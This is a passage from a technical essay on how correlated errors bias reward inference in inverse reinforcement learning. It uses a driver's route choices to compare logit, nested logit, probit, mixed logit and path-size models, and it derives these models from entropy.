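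Pairwise comparisons, which are also the usual data for chatbot reward models, show the same inflation. Suppose that each option's error is normal with variance σ², and that the errors of two options have correlation ρ. The difference between the errors has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Φ( (rᵢ − rⱼ) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An analyst who assumes ρ = 0 divides by σ√2 instead and infers a gap of (rᵢ − rⱼ)/√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 inflates the gap by 41%, 0.75 doubles it and 0.9 roughly triples it.

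The analyst still ranks each compared pair correctly, because the better option wins more than half the time for any ρ below 1, but can reverse the ranking of options that nobody compared directly. Suppose a poor side street has reward 0, a better side street has reward 1 and the motorway has reward 1.5, with σ = 1. The errors of the two side streets have correlation 0.75, and the motorway's error is independent. The better side street beats the poor one 92% of the time, and the motorway beats the poor one 86% of the time. Assuming independent errors, the analyst infers rewards of 2 for the better side street and 1.5 for the motorway, and so ranks them in the wrong order. If the data also included comparisons between those two, no single set of rewards would fit all three pairs under that assumption, and the estimates would be a compromise between them.

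### How the bias gets into the weights

IRL usually fits weights on features and not a separate reward for each option, so an error in a reward gap has to go into some weight. When the options in a group have equal rewards, the nested logit gives exactly the same probabilities as a logit in which each option's reward is

rᵢ − (1 − λ) log mᵢ

where mᵢ is the number of options in i's group, including i itself. Assuming independent errors therefore amounts to leaving out a feature, the logarithm of the number of near-copies. The weights on the recorded features make up for its absence to the extent that they vary with it.

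Suppose the motorway route is a mile longer than each of the three side streets, each extra mile lowers the driver's reward by 0.3, and distance is the only recorded feature. With λ = 0.5, this matches the earlier example, where the reward inferred with the logit was 0.25 higher for the motorway than for each side street. The extra mile is the only recorded difference between the motorway and the side streets, so the fitted weight on distance is +0.25 per mile. The analyst concludes that the driver likes long routes and will predict that she takes detours all over the city.

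A street grid produces many more near-copies. To cross a district by going five blocks east and five blocks north, a driver can choose among 252 shortest routes, each ten blocks long. If she regards them all as one option and takes them half the time, with the motorway taking the other half, the logit fits her choices only if each street route's reward is log 252, or 5.5, below the motorway's. If the number of blocks is the only feature that distinguishes the street routes from the motorway, this appears as a dislike of 0.55 per block. In a district twice as wide and twice as long, there are 184,756 shortest routes of 20 blocks, and the apparent dislike is 0.61 per block. As the grid grows, the figure approaches log 2, or 0.69. Because it changes so little with the size of the district, an analyst could easily mistake it for a stable preference. Some of the 1.4-second penalty that Ziebart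 and colleagues found for each additional road segment might come from this effect, since areas with more segments also offer more ways through.

The bias also depends on the analyst's list of options. If a driver splits her trips evenly between the motorway and a corridor of side streets, the false gap is zero when the analyst lists the corridor as one route, 1.10 when it is listed as three, and 2.30 when it is listed as ten. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that assuming the wrong set of options can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference.

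Inflation within groups also distorts the ratios between weights, which analysts rely on when the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Suppose a minute of driving lowers the driver's reward by 0.1 and a dollar of toll lowers it by 0.4, so she values her time at $15 an hour. The side streets take different amounts of time, and the motorway has a toll that changes daily. The analyst fits a logit with weights on minutes and dollars and a constant for the motorway. The weight on minutes is estimated from choices among the side streets, where the shared error cancels, and with λ = 0.5 it doubles to 0.2. The weight on dollars is estimated from switching between the motorway and the side streets as a whole, and stays at 0.4. The fitted reward therefore values her time at $30 an hour. A planner who relies on it would have her pay $4 to save ten minutes that are worth $2.50 to her.

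### A perfect fit to the old menu

The logit can infer the wrong rewards even when it fits the original menu perfectly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of zero, as it can for the car and the two buses. This is because drivers with different preferences can produce the same shares. With three side streets, anyone for whom Δ + λ log 3 = 0 takes the motorway on half her trips and each side street on a sixth. One such driver has λ near 0 and is indifferent between the motorway and a side street. Another has λ = 0.5 and prefers the motorway by 0.55. A third has independent errors and prefers it by 1.10. When only one side street stays open, they take the motorway on 50%, 63% and 75% of trips respectively. Fitted to their original choices, the logit infers the third driver's rewards for all three.

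Testing on held-out trips does not reveal the problem if they come from the same menu, because the model predicts them correctly. More trips from that menu only make the wrong estimate more precise. They may also carry less information than the same number of independent trips, because errors can persist from one day to the next. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by the same longer route four days in a row. A model that assumes independent errors and is given a reward favouring the shortest route still confidently predicts the shortest route on the fifth day.

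When the reward is unknown, an analyst who treats persistent errors as independent becomes overconfident. Suppose one of two routes is better by 1, and the analyst initially thinks either is equally likely to be the better one. If the errors are new each day, seeing the same route chosen four times gives odds of e⁴, or 55 to 1, that it is the better one. If a single error lasted all week, the four trips amount to one observation and the odds are e, or 2.7 to 1. An analyst who wrongly assumes new errors each day would therefore be 98% sure when they should be 73% sure.

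### When the assumption does no harm

Assuming independent noise gives the right rewards if the errors left unexplained by the recorded features are independent. Even if they aren't, the fitted reward still works for predicting or imitating choices from the original menu, provided the model fits the choice shares on that menu.

Some forms of correlation also leave reward gaps intact. An error that all the options share adds the same amount to each and cancels from every comparison. If every pair of options has normal errors with the same variance and the same correlation, the analyst misjudges only the overall scale of the reward, which is arbitrary. If the options fall into groups of equal size with the same λ, each group receives the same false penalty, so the gaps between groups are correct. Differences within groups are still too large, but their order is correct because dividing by λ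 cannot change the sign of a difference. If one option is better than another by much more than (1 − λ) log m, their ranking is still correct even though the size of the gap is wrong.

The weights may also be usable when the menus vary. If some trips offer many near-copies of the fast route and others offer many near-copies of the scenic one, the number of copies has little relation to speed or scenery, so the weights on these features should keep roughly the right ratio. In a passage from *Logit* quoted in the blog post *logit choice model* (2019), Train (2012) judges that violations of the logit's assumptions seem to matter less for estimating average preferences than for forecasting how people substitute between options. That is reasonable for tastes that vary unpredictably around an average, but it does not apply to the street grid, where near-copies accumulate with every block and the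 estimate of the average preference is wrong.

### General results on wrong models of behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an algorithm that assumes one model of behaviour can learn a useful reward from a person who follows another. They assume unlimited data and an algorithm that finds a reward under which its model reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, as the logit does for the driver's single menu. Boltzmann rationality, one of the models they study, is the logit in optimal values that Bayesian IRL assumes, and for a single choice it is the ordinary logit.

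They prove that an algorithm based on this model is guaranteed to find the right optimal policies if and only if the person takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often. The driver who prefers side streets by less than (1 − λ) log m breaks this condition, because each side street is better than the motorway but she takes the motorway more often than any one side street.

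Recovering the correct ordering of all policies is much harder. The algorithm does so only if the person differs from the model in nothing but temperature, which is how noisy the choices are. In a single choice, a policy is a lottery over the options, and two rewards rank all lotteries the same way only if the gaps between options under one reward are a fixed positive multiple of the gaps under the other. Doubling the weight on minutes but not on dollars violates this condition. For maximum causal entropy, Skalse and Abate find that the algorithm likewise recovers the ordering only if the model is wrong about nothing but the weight on the entropy term. They give no simple condition for recovering the optimal policies in that model, where even a person who fits the model perfectly may take suboptimal actions with high probability.

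An all-or-nothing standard doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they order all policies identically. It shows that a logit-type model keeps the error below a threshold ε only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for some reward within ε of the true one. The driver with correlated errors behaves like a logit driver who values each side street less by (1 − λ) log m. When Δ is between 0 and that amount, this logit driver's reward and the true one rank the routes in opposite orders, and their distance is 1, the maximum. Such a Δ exists whenever λ is below 1 and there is more than one side street, so any correlation rules out a guarantee for this menu.

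The same paper proves that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, no model can guarantee that a small disturbance to the behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Intuitively, a driver who is nearly indifferent between two routes chooses almost evenly whichever she prefers, so a slight disturbance can reverse the inferred preference. This error often does little harm, because the distance measure ignores the stakes, and an almost indifferent driver loses little when sent down the wrong road. The loss can be larger with near-copies. If her errors are mistakes, a planner who follows the fitted reward can reduce her reward by almost (1 − λ) log m per trip.

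Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too begin with a negative result: for any data set from a task with continuous actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose reward parameters are far from the fitted ones. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Under a further assumption they then prove a bound,

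E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ̂ and θ* are the fitted and true parameters, and D is the average divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions at the true reward. The assumption is strong log-concavity, which says that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards at least as sharply as the constant c requires.

An example with three side streets, λ near 0 and Δ = 0 shows how much error the bound allows. At the true rewards, the logit gives each of the four routes a quarter of the trips, while the true shares are a sixth for each side street and a half for the other route, so D = 0.144. For gaps between 0 and log 3, the assumption holds with c = 0.1875. The bound then allows an error of up to 1.24 in the gap, and the actual error is 1.10. The theorem applies to this driver but still allows a seriously wrong answer. It does ensure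 that the error shrinks to zero as the noise model approaches the truth.

Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrations by people who underestimated randomness, discounted the future too heavily or were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward was small when the assumed model was close to the simulated person's behaviour. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad. These players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The model's estimate of where they were trying to land improved as the researchers mixed more of the observed human behaviour into it. These tests had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the pad, so they could not show whether a wrong model distorts the trade-off between two features. They also did not vary the number of similar options.

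Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. They add that two rewards can have similar parameters yet rank policies in opposite orders, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to compare how a person's irrationality affects reward inference with how modelling that irrationality wrongly affects it. When the algorithm knew which kind of irrationality the person had, inference was sometimes worse than with a rational person and sometimes better. Assuming Boltzmann rationality regardless made inference worse by far more than any of these differences. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a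 larger one is too far away for her to consider. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

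## Which models from choice theory allow correlated errors, and what reward does each infer?

The driver in the earlier example takes the motorway, A, on half her trips and each of three side-street routes, B1, B2 and B3, on a sixth, so the logit infers a reward for A that is 1.10 higher than for each B. Suppose all four routes are four miles long and the side-street routes share three of those miles. If each mile adds an independent error of equal variance, the errors of any two B routes have a correlation of 0.75, which violates the logit's assumption that errors are independent across routes.

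Several models from choice theory allow correlated errors, but we can't choose between them by how well they fit the data from a single menu. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) cites a result by Andriy Norets and Satoru Takahashi that applies when every option on the menu has some chance of being chosen. Under mild conditions, an analyst can then fix almost any joint distribution for the errors and still find rewards that reproduce the observed shares exactly. The models differ in the rewards they infer from the driver's trips and in what they predict when the menu changes. To make the rewards comparable, each option's total error below has the variance of a standard Gumbel, π²/6, unless stated otherwise.

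### Nested logit

The nested logit puts similar options into groups, called nests, and splits each error into a part that the whole nest shares and a part that belongs to the option alone:

εᵢ = ηₙ + λeᵢ

The eᵢ are independent standard Gumbel errors, and ηₙ is the same for every option in nest n. The total has to be standard Gumbel again, which raises the question of whether a suitable ηₙ exists. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Steven Lerman conjectured in 1985 that it does, and Galichon (2019), in *On the representation of the nested logit model*, gives a two-line proof. Let Z be a positive random variable for which E[exp(−tZ)] = exp(−t^λ); such a variable exists for every λ between 0 and 1. Then

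P(e + log Z ≤ x) = E[exp(−Z e^(−x))] = exp(−e^(−λx))

This is a Gumbel distribution stretched by a factor of 1/λ, so multiplying by λ gives a standard Gumbel. The shared part is η = λ log Z.

The individual part of each error, λe, has variance λ²π²/6, and the shared part supplies the rest of the total variance, π²/6, so two errors in the same nest have correlation 1 − λ². Using 1 − λ instead is an easy mistake that understates the correlation. The driver's correlation of 0.75 corresponds to λ = 0.5.

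Her choice probabilities can be worked out from the bottom up.

1. Among the side streets, the shared error cancels. What remains is a logit with noise of scale λ, so P(i | n) = e^(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/λ), with the sum over the nest.
2. The logarithm of that denominator, Iₙ = log Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/λ), is called the inclusive value of the nest. The best option in the nest has utility λIₙ plus a standard Gumbel error.
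3. The choice between nests is therefore an ordinary logit in which nest n has reward λIₙ, so P(n) = e^(λIₙ) / Σₘ e^(λIₘ). For a nest with one member, such as the motorway, λI is simply that member's reward.
4. The probability of an option is P(i) = P(i | n) · P(n).

Hess (2026) stresses in *Nested logit* that this product is a property of the probabilities, not a description of behaviour. The driver need not decide on side streets first and then pick one. IIA still holds between two options in the same nest, but not between options in different nests.

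To infer a reward, an analyst runs the steps backwards. For any side street i,

rᵢ − r(A) = λ log P(i | B) + log[P(B) / P(A)]

where P(B) is the share of all the side streets together. The driver splits her trips evenly between the motorway and the side streets, so the second term is zero. The first is 0.5 × log(1/3), which puts A 0.55 above each B, half the logit's figure.

When the reward includes features, an analyst can fit the model in two stages, as Ransom explains in the lecture slides *GEV*. The analyst first fits a logit to the side-street trips alone, which gives the weights divided by λ. The analyst then computes the inclusive value of the side streets on each trip and enters it as a feature in a second logit, between the nests, where its coefficient is λ. For the earlier driver whose time was worth $15 an hour, the first stage gives a weight of 0.2 per minute and the second gives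 λ = 0.5, so the true weight is their product, 0.1. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, a guide to fitting such models in the statistical language R, notes that the two-stage method is consistent but uses the data less efficiently than maximising the full likelihood at once. Both methods have explicit formulas and need little computation, which Hensher and Greene give as a reason why the nested logit remains in use although less restrictive models exist.

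### Which values of λ make sense

An unconstrained fit can return a λ above 1. The shared error would then have negative variance, so the decomposition breaks down. The choice probabilities are still positive and add up to one, but they may not be consistent with any random utility model. When the reward of B2 rises slightly, the logarithm of P(B1) changes at the rate

P(B2 | B) · (1 − P(B) − 1/λ)

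If this rate is positive, improving one side street attracts drivers to another, which cannot happen when people maximise utility with errors that do not depend on the rewards. The rate is never positive for λ up to 1, and becomes positive once λ exceeds 1/(1 − P(B)). That limit is 2 if the side streets take half of all trips and 1.11 if they take a tenth. Hess cites several papers showing that an estimate above 1 can be compatible with utility maximisation over the range of the data. Only values between 0 and 1 are compatible with it for every possible set of rewards.

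Nests can contain smaller nests, and a published parameter for an inner nest may be measured against its parent or against the whole tree. Suppose that B1 and B2 form a nest inside the side-street nest, and that the parameters are 0.5 for the outer nest and 0.8 for the inner one, measured against its parent. This model is sound. The inner nest's parameter against the whole tree is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so by Galichon's formula B1 and B2 have correlation 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, while B3 has correlation 0.75 with each of them. Someone who took 0.8 to be measured against the whole tree would conclude that the inner nest had less correlation than the outer one, and would reject the model. According to Hess, software packages also report different quantities, with Apollo giving λ measured against the whole tree and Biogeme giving scales, which are 1/λ.

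A more serious difference between implementations is that some leave out the division by λ in step 1. Aboutaleb, Ben-Akiva and Jaillet (2020), in *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models*, describe the versions with and without the division as equivalent up to normalisation. Hess disagrees, and the algebra supports him. Without the division, a weight θ on minutes has the same effect as a weight of λθ in the nested logit proper. If λ is 0.5 for the side streets and 1 for the motorway, a minute on a side street counts half as much as a minute on the motorway, although the analyst specified one weight for both. The versions agree when every nest has the same λ, including nests with a single member. Otherwise, reading θ as the driver's reward gives the wrong reward for some of the roads.

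The analyst also has to choose the nests. Three options allow four different trees, and the number grows quickly as options are added. Aboutaleb and colleagues say that the choice is often ad hoc and that the estimated weights depend on it. They use integer optimisation to choose the nests, scale parameters and weights. These have to be chosen together because the errors are whatever the reward leaves out, so adding a feature can change which errors are correlated. Their algorithm recovered the true tree from simulated data, but it searches only among trees, and road networks often don't fit a tree structure.

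### Options that belong to several groups

If B3 crosses the same bridge as the motorway, it shares one source of error with A and another with B1 and B2, but it can go in only one branch of a tree.

The economist Daniel McFadden solved this in 1978 with a family of models that he called generalised extreme value. Write yᵢ = e^(rᵢ). An analyst picks a function G of the y's that meets four conditions: it is never negative; doubling every y doubles it; it grows without limit as any y does; and its mixed derivatives alternate in sign, starting with a first derivative that is not negative. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, shows that

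P(i) = yᵢ Gᵢ / G

is then a random utility model, where Gᵢ is the derivative of G with respect to yᵢ. The expected utility of the best option is log G plus Euler's constant, 0.577, which disappears if the errors have mean zero. The sum of the y's gives the logit, and the nested logit comes from

G = Σₙ (Σᵢ yᵢ^(1/λₙ))^(λₙ)

where the inner sum covers the members of nest n. The conditions on G do the work of a proof: an analyst who can check them does not have to construct the errors.

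McFadden's formula allows the groups to overlap. The cross-nested logit gives each option a share αᵢₙ in each group, with each option's shares adding up to one, and replaces yᵢ in the formula with αᵢₙyᵢ. Ransom's slides describe an application by Timothy Bresnahan, Scott Stern and Manuel Trajtenberg to personal computers in the late 1980s. A machine could resemble others because it had a well-known brand, because it used the latest technology, or both, and no single tree would have captured both kinds of similarity.

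For the driver, suppose B3 belongs half to a bridge group with the motorway, A, and half to the side-street group, with λ equal to 0.5 in both. The observed shares then imply that A's reward is 0.69 above that of B1 and B2 but only 0.28 above that of B3. B3 competes closely with the motorway as well as with the other side streets, so it needs a higher reward than B1 or B2 to get the same sixth of her trips.

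This flexibility requires the analyst to make many more decisions. An analyst could make every road segment a group and give each route a share in proportion to its length, but the shares and the λ of each group all affect the inferred reward. The main difficulty is justifying these numbers, since the formula is still explicit and the probabilities are easy to compute.

### Probit

The probit model specifies the correlations directly. The errors are jointly normal with covariance matrix Ω, and the driver takes route i with probability

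P(i) = ∫ 1[rᵢ + εᵢ > rⱼ + εⱼ for all j ≠ i] φ(ε; Ω) dε

where φ is the normal density and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ω can express overlapping groups, unequal variances and negative correlations. For routes it has a natural reading: if every mile adds an independent normal error, the covariance of two routes is proportional to the miles they share.

The analyst cannot recover all of Ω from choices. With four options, Ω has ten distinct entries, four variances and six covariances. Only differences between utilities affect the choice, and the differences between A's utility and the other three have a covariance matrix with six distinct entries. Fixing one of these as the unit of measurement leaves five free. With eleven routes, Ω has 66 distinct entries, of which 54 are free by the same count. The driver's choice shares on one menu of four routes give only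 three independent numbers, and the analyst needs to estimate three reward differences from them as well as the five free entries. So the matrix has to come from the road map, from choices on other menus or from an assumption.

If the analyst takes the correlations from the map, 0.75 among the B routes and zero between A and each B route, the shares imply that A's reward is 0.42 standard deviations above each B route's. This gap is 0.54 in Gumbel units, close to the nested logit estimate. With independent normal errors, the gap is 1.07 in the same units, close to the logit estimate.

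The integral has no closed form with three or more options. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, attributes most of the field's progress to simulation, which estimates such integrals from random draws. The crudest method draws many sets of errors and counts how often each route has the highest utility. The count jumps as the weights change, and it can be zero for a route the driver took, which makes its log-likelihood negative infinity. The better-known Geweke–Hajivassiliou–Keane simulator avoids both problems by drawing the errors one at a time, each from the range in which the observed route can still have the highest utility, and multiplying the probabilities of those ranges. The transport researcher Chandra Bhat instead replaces the full likelihood with a product of likelihoods for small sets of outcomes. *The MACML Estimation of the Normally-Mixed Multinomial Logit Model*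 (2011) describes this approach as particularly suited to probit and extends it to logit models with normal mixing. Either method must be repeated for every observation each time the weights change.

### Mixed logit

A mixed logit keeps independent Gumbel errors but lets the reward weights vary. If they have density g, then

P(i) = ∫ [e^(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(β·xⱼ)] g(β) dβ

where xᵢ are the features of option i. The integral again needs simulation, but an easier kind: draw β many times, compute the logit for each draw, and average. The average changes smoothly with the parameters and is never zero.

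The weights can vary because drivers differ or because one driver's tastes change from trip to trip. In either case, options with the same features gain and lose utility together. For example, suppose the side streets have an indicator feature whose weight has variance s². The errors of any two B routes then have covariance s², as with the varying taste for a bridge. The random weight can also represent a shared error without being interpreted as a taste. SAS's documentation page *Mixed Logit Model* gives the utility an extra error component that may be correlated across options. Galichon shows that even the nested logit is a mixed logit, with log Z as the extra component.

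Mixing also handles errors that persist across a person's choices. If a driver keeps the same β on every trip, the probability of her whole record is found by integrating the product of her logit probabilities over β, rather than multiplying separate integrals for each trip.

The size of the estimated reward gap depends on how the errors are scaled. A mixed logit can add one normal component with variance s² = π²/2 to all three B routes and an independent one with the same variance to A. The errors of any two B routes again have correlation 0.75. Software normally fixes the Gumbel part at its standard scale, so it would report that A is 1.10 above each B, as the plain logit does. It would report 1.10 for any s, because the components are symmetric and the driver takes A on half her trips. But the total error now has twice the standard deviation of a standard Gumbel, so if the total is rescaled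 to match that Gumbel, the gap is 0.55. Comparing only the reported coefficients would therefore hide the correlation's effect on predictions for new menus. If only A and B1 remain, the logit predicts that A will get 75% of the trips and the mixed logit predicts 62%.

### How general the mixed logit is

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired under mild conditions, including continuous preferences, a bounded range of features and no ties. The proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial in the features with random coefficients, then adds Gumbel errors so small that they rarely change which option is best. The random coefficients therefore account for the whole pattern of correlation.

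McFadden and Train note that the theorem does not show how many polynomial terms a good approximation needs or which distribution the coefficients should have, and that the data may not determine the parameters even if a good approximation exists. They add that if the polynomial is exact, the fit improves as the Gumbel errors shrink relative to the rest of the utility, so the estimated coefficients grow without limit. They think this rarely matters in practice, since a real specification always misses something. They also cite simulation studies in which fairly simple mixtures captured complex patterns, and others in which a mixed logit approximated a probit as accurately and quickly as direct simulation did.

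Most applications use rewards that are linear in a few recorded features, and the theorem guarantees little for these. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) notes that general mixtures are so flexible that they are hard to estimate, and that the linear version is popular because it is more restricted. Chang and colleagues work out how restricted it is by asking when a model with random coefficients, given a fixed list of options, can approximate every random utility model on all menus at once. It can do so if and only if the feature vectors are affinely independent, which means that no option's features are a weighted average of the others', with weights that add up to one and may be negative. The number of features must therefore be at least the number of options minus one, so four routes need at least three features, and distance and the number of traffic lights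 are not enough. The condition also fails if B1 and B2 have the same value on every feature, however many features there are.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the failure with DVD sales data, using four products and two features. Half of the possible strict rankings of the products were impossible under a linear mixed logit, whatever distribution of weights the analyst chose. No distribution let the model predict much switching between products 1 and 3, or between 2 and 4. They then construct a case in which a retailer has to drop product 1 or product 2. Buyers of product 1 would switch to product 3, while buyers of product 2 would leave without buying anything. The model cannot predict the switch to product 3, so it may recommend dropping product 2. In IRL terms, the fitted reward is wrong about people's second choices.

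An analyst can always meet the condition by giving each route its own indicator with a random weight. But this amounts to choosing a covariance matrix for the routes, as in the probit, so the model again has too many parameters.

### Leaving the errors alone and adjusting the reward

Transport researchers often avoid correlated errors altogether. They keep the logit and give each route an extra term that depends on its overlap with the others. In a path-size logit, the term is the logarithm of

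PSᵢ = Σₐ (lₐ / Lᵢ) · (1 / Nₐ)

where the sum covers the links of route i, lₐ is the length of link a, Lᵢ is the length of the route and Nₐ is the number of routes on the menu that use the link. A route that shares nothing has a path size of 1 and gets no penalty. Each side-street route has three quarters of its length on links that three routes use, so its path size is 0.75/3 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the term has a coefficient of 1, each B loses log 2, or 0.69. The rest of the logit's false gap remains, so the analyst infers that A is 0.41 above each B.

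The C-logit subtracts a commonality factor instead. In its simplest form, this factor is the logarithm of Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ/√(LᵢLⱼ), where Lᵢ is the length of route i, Lᵢⱼ is the length that routes i and j share, and the sum includes the route itself. For a side street it equals log(1 + 0.75 + 0.75), or 0.92, and the inferred gap falls to 0.18. When m routes coincide completely, both corrections subtract log m, as the nested logit does when λ approaches 0. When routes overlap partially, the corrections differ from the nested logit and from each other, because their formulas compute the penalty directly from shared length, not from a distribution of errors.

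These models are appealing because their probabilities keep the logit form and so are fast to compute. *A Combined Convex Model for Travel Demand Forecasting* (Kim, Samaranayake and Wischik, 2023) uses a path-size logit for routes so that a model of a whole region's travel remains a convex problem with a unique solution.

However, the penalty depends on the menu, so it can produce results that no random utility model allows. Suppose the motorway A and one side street B have equal rewards and each gets half the trips. The analyst then adds a route C that shares three of B's four miles and then makes a detour so unpleasant that nobody takes it. B's path size falls to 0.75/2 + 0.25 = 0.625, and the predicted share of A rises from 50% to 62%. This violates regularity, because adding a route has increased the share of an existing one. In a nested logit, C would add almost nothing to the inclusive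 value and the shares would stay the same. The correction therefore works only if the analyst lists only routes that the driver would seriously consider.

A similarity term also does not correct the inflation within a group. All three B routes have the same path size, so the term cancels when they are compared. If the driver took B1, B2 and B3 on 25%, 15% and 10% of trips, the path-size logit would give B1 a reward 0.92 higher than B3's, as the plain logit does. The nested logit with λ = 0.5 would halve this difference to 0.46.

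### The same trips under each model

All the models below exactly reproduce the driver's shares, which are 50% for A and 16.7% for each B. The last column gives each model's predicted share for A if B2 and B3 close.

| Model | What the analyst assumes | Reward of A above each B | Share of A against B1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Independent Gumbel errors | 1.10 | 75% |
| Probit, independent | Independent normal errors | 1.07 | 72% |
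| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | B errors correlated at 0.75 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Probit, correlated | B errors correlated at 0.75 | 0.54 | 62% |
| Mixed logit | Normal component shared by the B routes, correlation 0.75 | 0.55 | 62% |
| Cross-nested logit, λ = 0.5 | B3 half grouped with A | 0.69 for B1 and B2, 0.28 for B3 | 67% |
| Path-size logit | Independent errors, penalty from path size | 0.41 | 60% |
| C-logit | Independent errors, penalty from pairwise overlap | 0.18 | 55% |
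| Nested logit, λ near 0 | B errors almost identical | 0 | 50% |

Changing the error distribution from Gumbel to normal moves the inferred gap by at most 0.03, while raising the correlation from 0 to 0.75 halves it. The assumption of independence therefore matters more than the assumption of a Gumbel shape. The choice between nested logit, probit and mixed logit matters little here because all three represent the same correlation. It matters more when the groups overlap or when tastes for several features vary together.

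Random utility alone implies only that A's share will be between 50% and 83% after B2 and B3 close. By regularity, closing them cannot lower the share of A below 50% or that of B1 below a sixth. The shares on the first menu are compatible with every value in that range. At the upper end, everyone who used B2 or B3 would switch to the motorway. The road map makes this implausible, since the B routes share three miles out of four, but the choice shares alone do not rule it out.

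A driver's errors could be correlated even if her choices followed a logit on every menu, which is another weakness of the logit row. de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, recall that certain correlated Gumbel errors also produce logit probabilities. A simple case is a nested logit that puts all four routes in one nest. Step 1 is then the whole model, a logit with every reward divided by λ. Logit choices therefore rule out correlations that are stronger between some pairs of options than others, as in the side-street example, but not a correlation that all the options share equally.

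### The entropy behind each model

Ziebart and colleagues derived the logit from maximum entropy without mentioning errors, so their argument might seem to support the logit even when errors are correlated. But the result depends on the measure of entropy. Write qₙ for the total probability of nest n, and suppose that the driver chooses q to maximise

Σ qᵢrᵢ − Σ qₙ log qₙ − λ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/qₙ)

The middle term is the entropy of the choice between nests, and the last is λ times the average entropy of the choice within them. When λ = 1 they add up to the ordinary entropy, and the solution is the logit. For other values, setting the derivative with respect to qᵢ to zero gives

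rᵢ − λ log qᵢ − (1 − λ) log qₙ = c

where c is the same for every option. Solving for qᵢ and summing over the nest gives qₙ proportional to e^(λIₙ) and qᵢ/qₙ = e^(rᵢ/λ)/e^(Iₙ), which is the nested logit. A distribution that matches the average features and maximises this modified entropy is likewise a nested logit, with rewards θ · f.

The difference is clearest when there are no features to match and all the rewards are zero. Ordinary entropy then gives each of the four routes 25%. With λ = 0.5, A gets 37% and each side street 21%. As λ approaches 0, A's share approaches half and each side street's approaches a sixth, which are the driver's observed shares. The logit explains these shares by a preference of 1.10 for the motorway, but they are also the most random behaviour possible for someone with no preference, if variety among near-identical routes does not count. The maximum-entropy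 principle does not determine whether it should count. An analyst who uses ordinary entropy over a list of routes assumes that all of them are equally distinct.

The construction extends beyond the nested logit. For any random utility model, let W(r) be the expected utility of the best option. W is convex, and its derivative with respect to rᵢ is the probability of choosing i. The function

H(q) = minᵣ [W(r) − Σ qᵢrᵢ]

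then plays the part of the entropy, and the model's choice probabilities maximise Σ qᵢrᵢ + H(q). Probit and mixed logit have such functions too, although no simple formula for them. Kim and colleagues report an interpretation of the entropy term as the gain in utility from having a greater variety of choices. On that reading, correlated errors reduce the gain, because a second side street offers little that the first does not.

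Not every concave entropy corresponds to a random utility model. When λ is above 1, the modified entropy of the nested logit is still concave, so the maximisation has a unique solution, but the resulting probabilities may not come from any random utility model. These probabilities would describe a driver who values variety among side streets more than variety between the side streets and the motorway.

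Replacing the entropy also means that matching the average features and maximising the likelihood can give different weights. The two methods agree for the logit, but generally not for a nested logit with λ below 1, because the logarithm of P(i) is no longer the reward minus a constant common to all routes. If the nested logit is correct, both methods approach the true weights as the data grow. If it is wrong, they can produce different rewards, and an analyst has to decide whether the fitted model should reproduce the driver's average mileage and turns or assign the highest probability to the routes she took.

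## How can correlated noise be built into decisions made step by step?

A driver who chooses one turn at a time never compares whole routes, so an analyst has no list of routes to sort into nests. Correlation has to come from the shocks at each junction or from something that lasts from one junction to the next. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that "correlation" has several meanings here that are not interchangeable. Routes that share links have correlated total utilities. A driver's lasting habits correlate her errors across trips. The shocks to different turns at the same junction can be correlated, and congestion links the choices of different drivers. A model can allow for one of these kinds of correlation and rule out the others.

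### A noise scale for each junction

The recursive logit, which Mogens Fosgerau, Emma Frejinger and Anders Karlström proposed in 2013, has the IIA property because it amounts to a logit over whole routes. The nested recursive logit, which Tien Mai developed with Fosgerau and Frejinger in 2015, makes one change: the shocks at each state s have their own scale μ(s). The recursion becomes

V(s) = μ(s) log Σₐ exp( (r(s, a) + V(s′)) / μ(s) )

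π(a | s) = exp( (r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)) / μ(s) )

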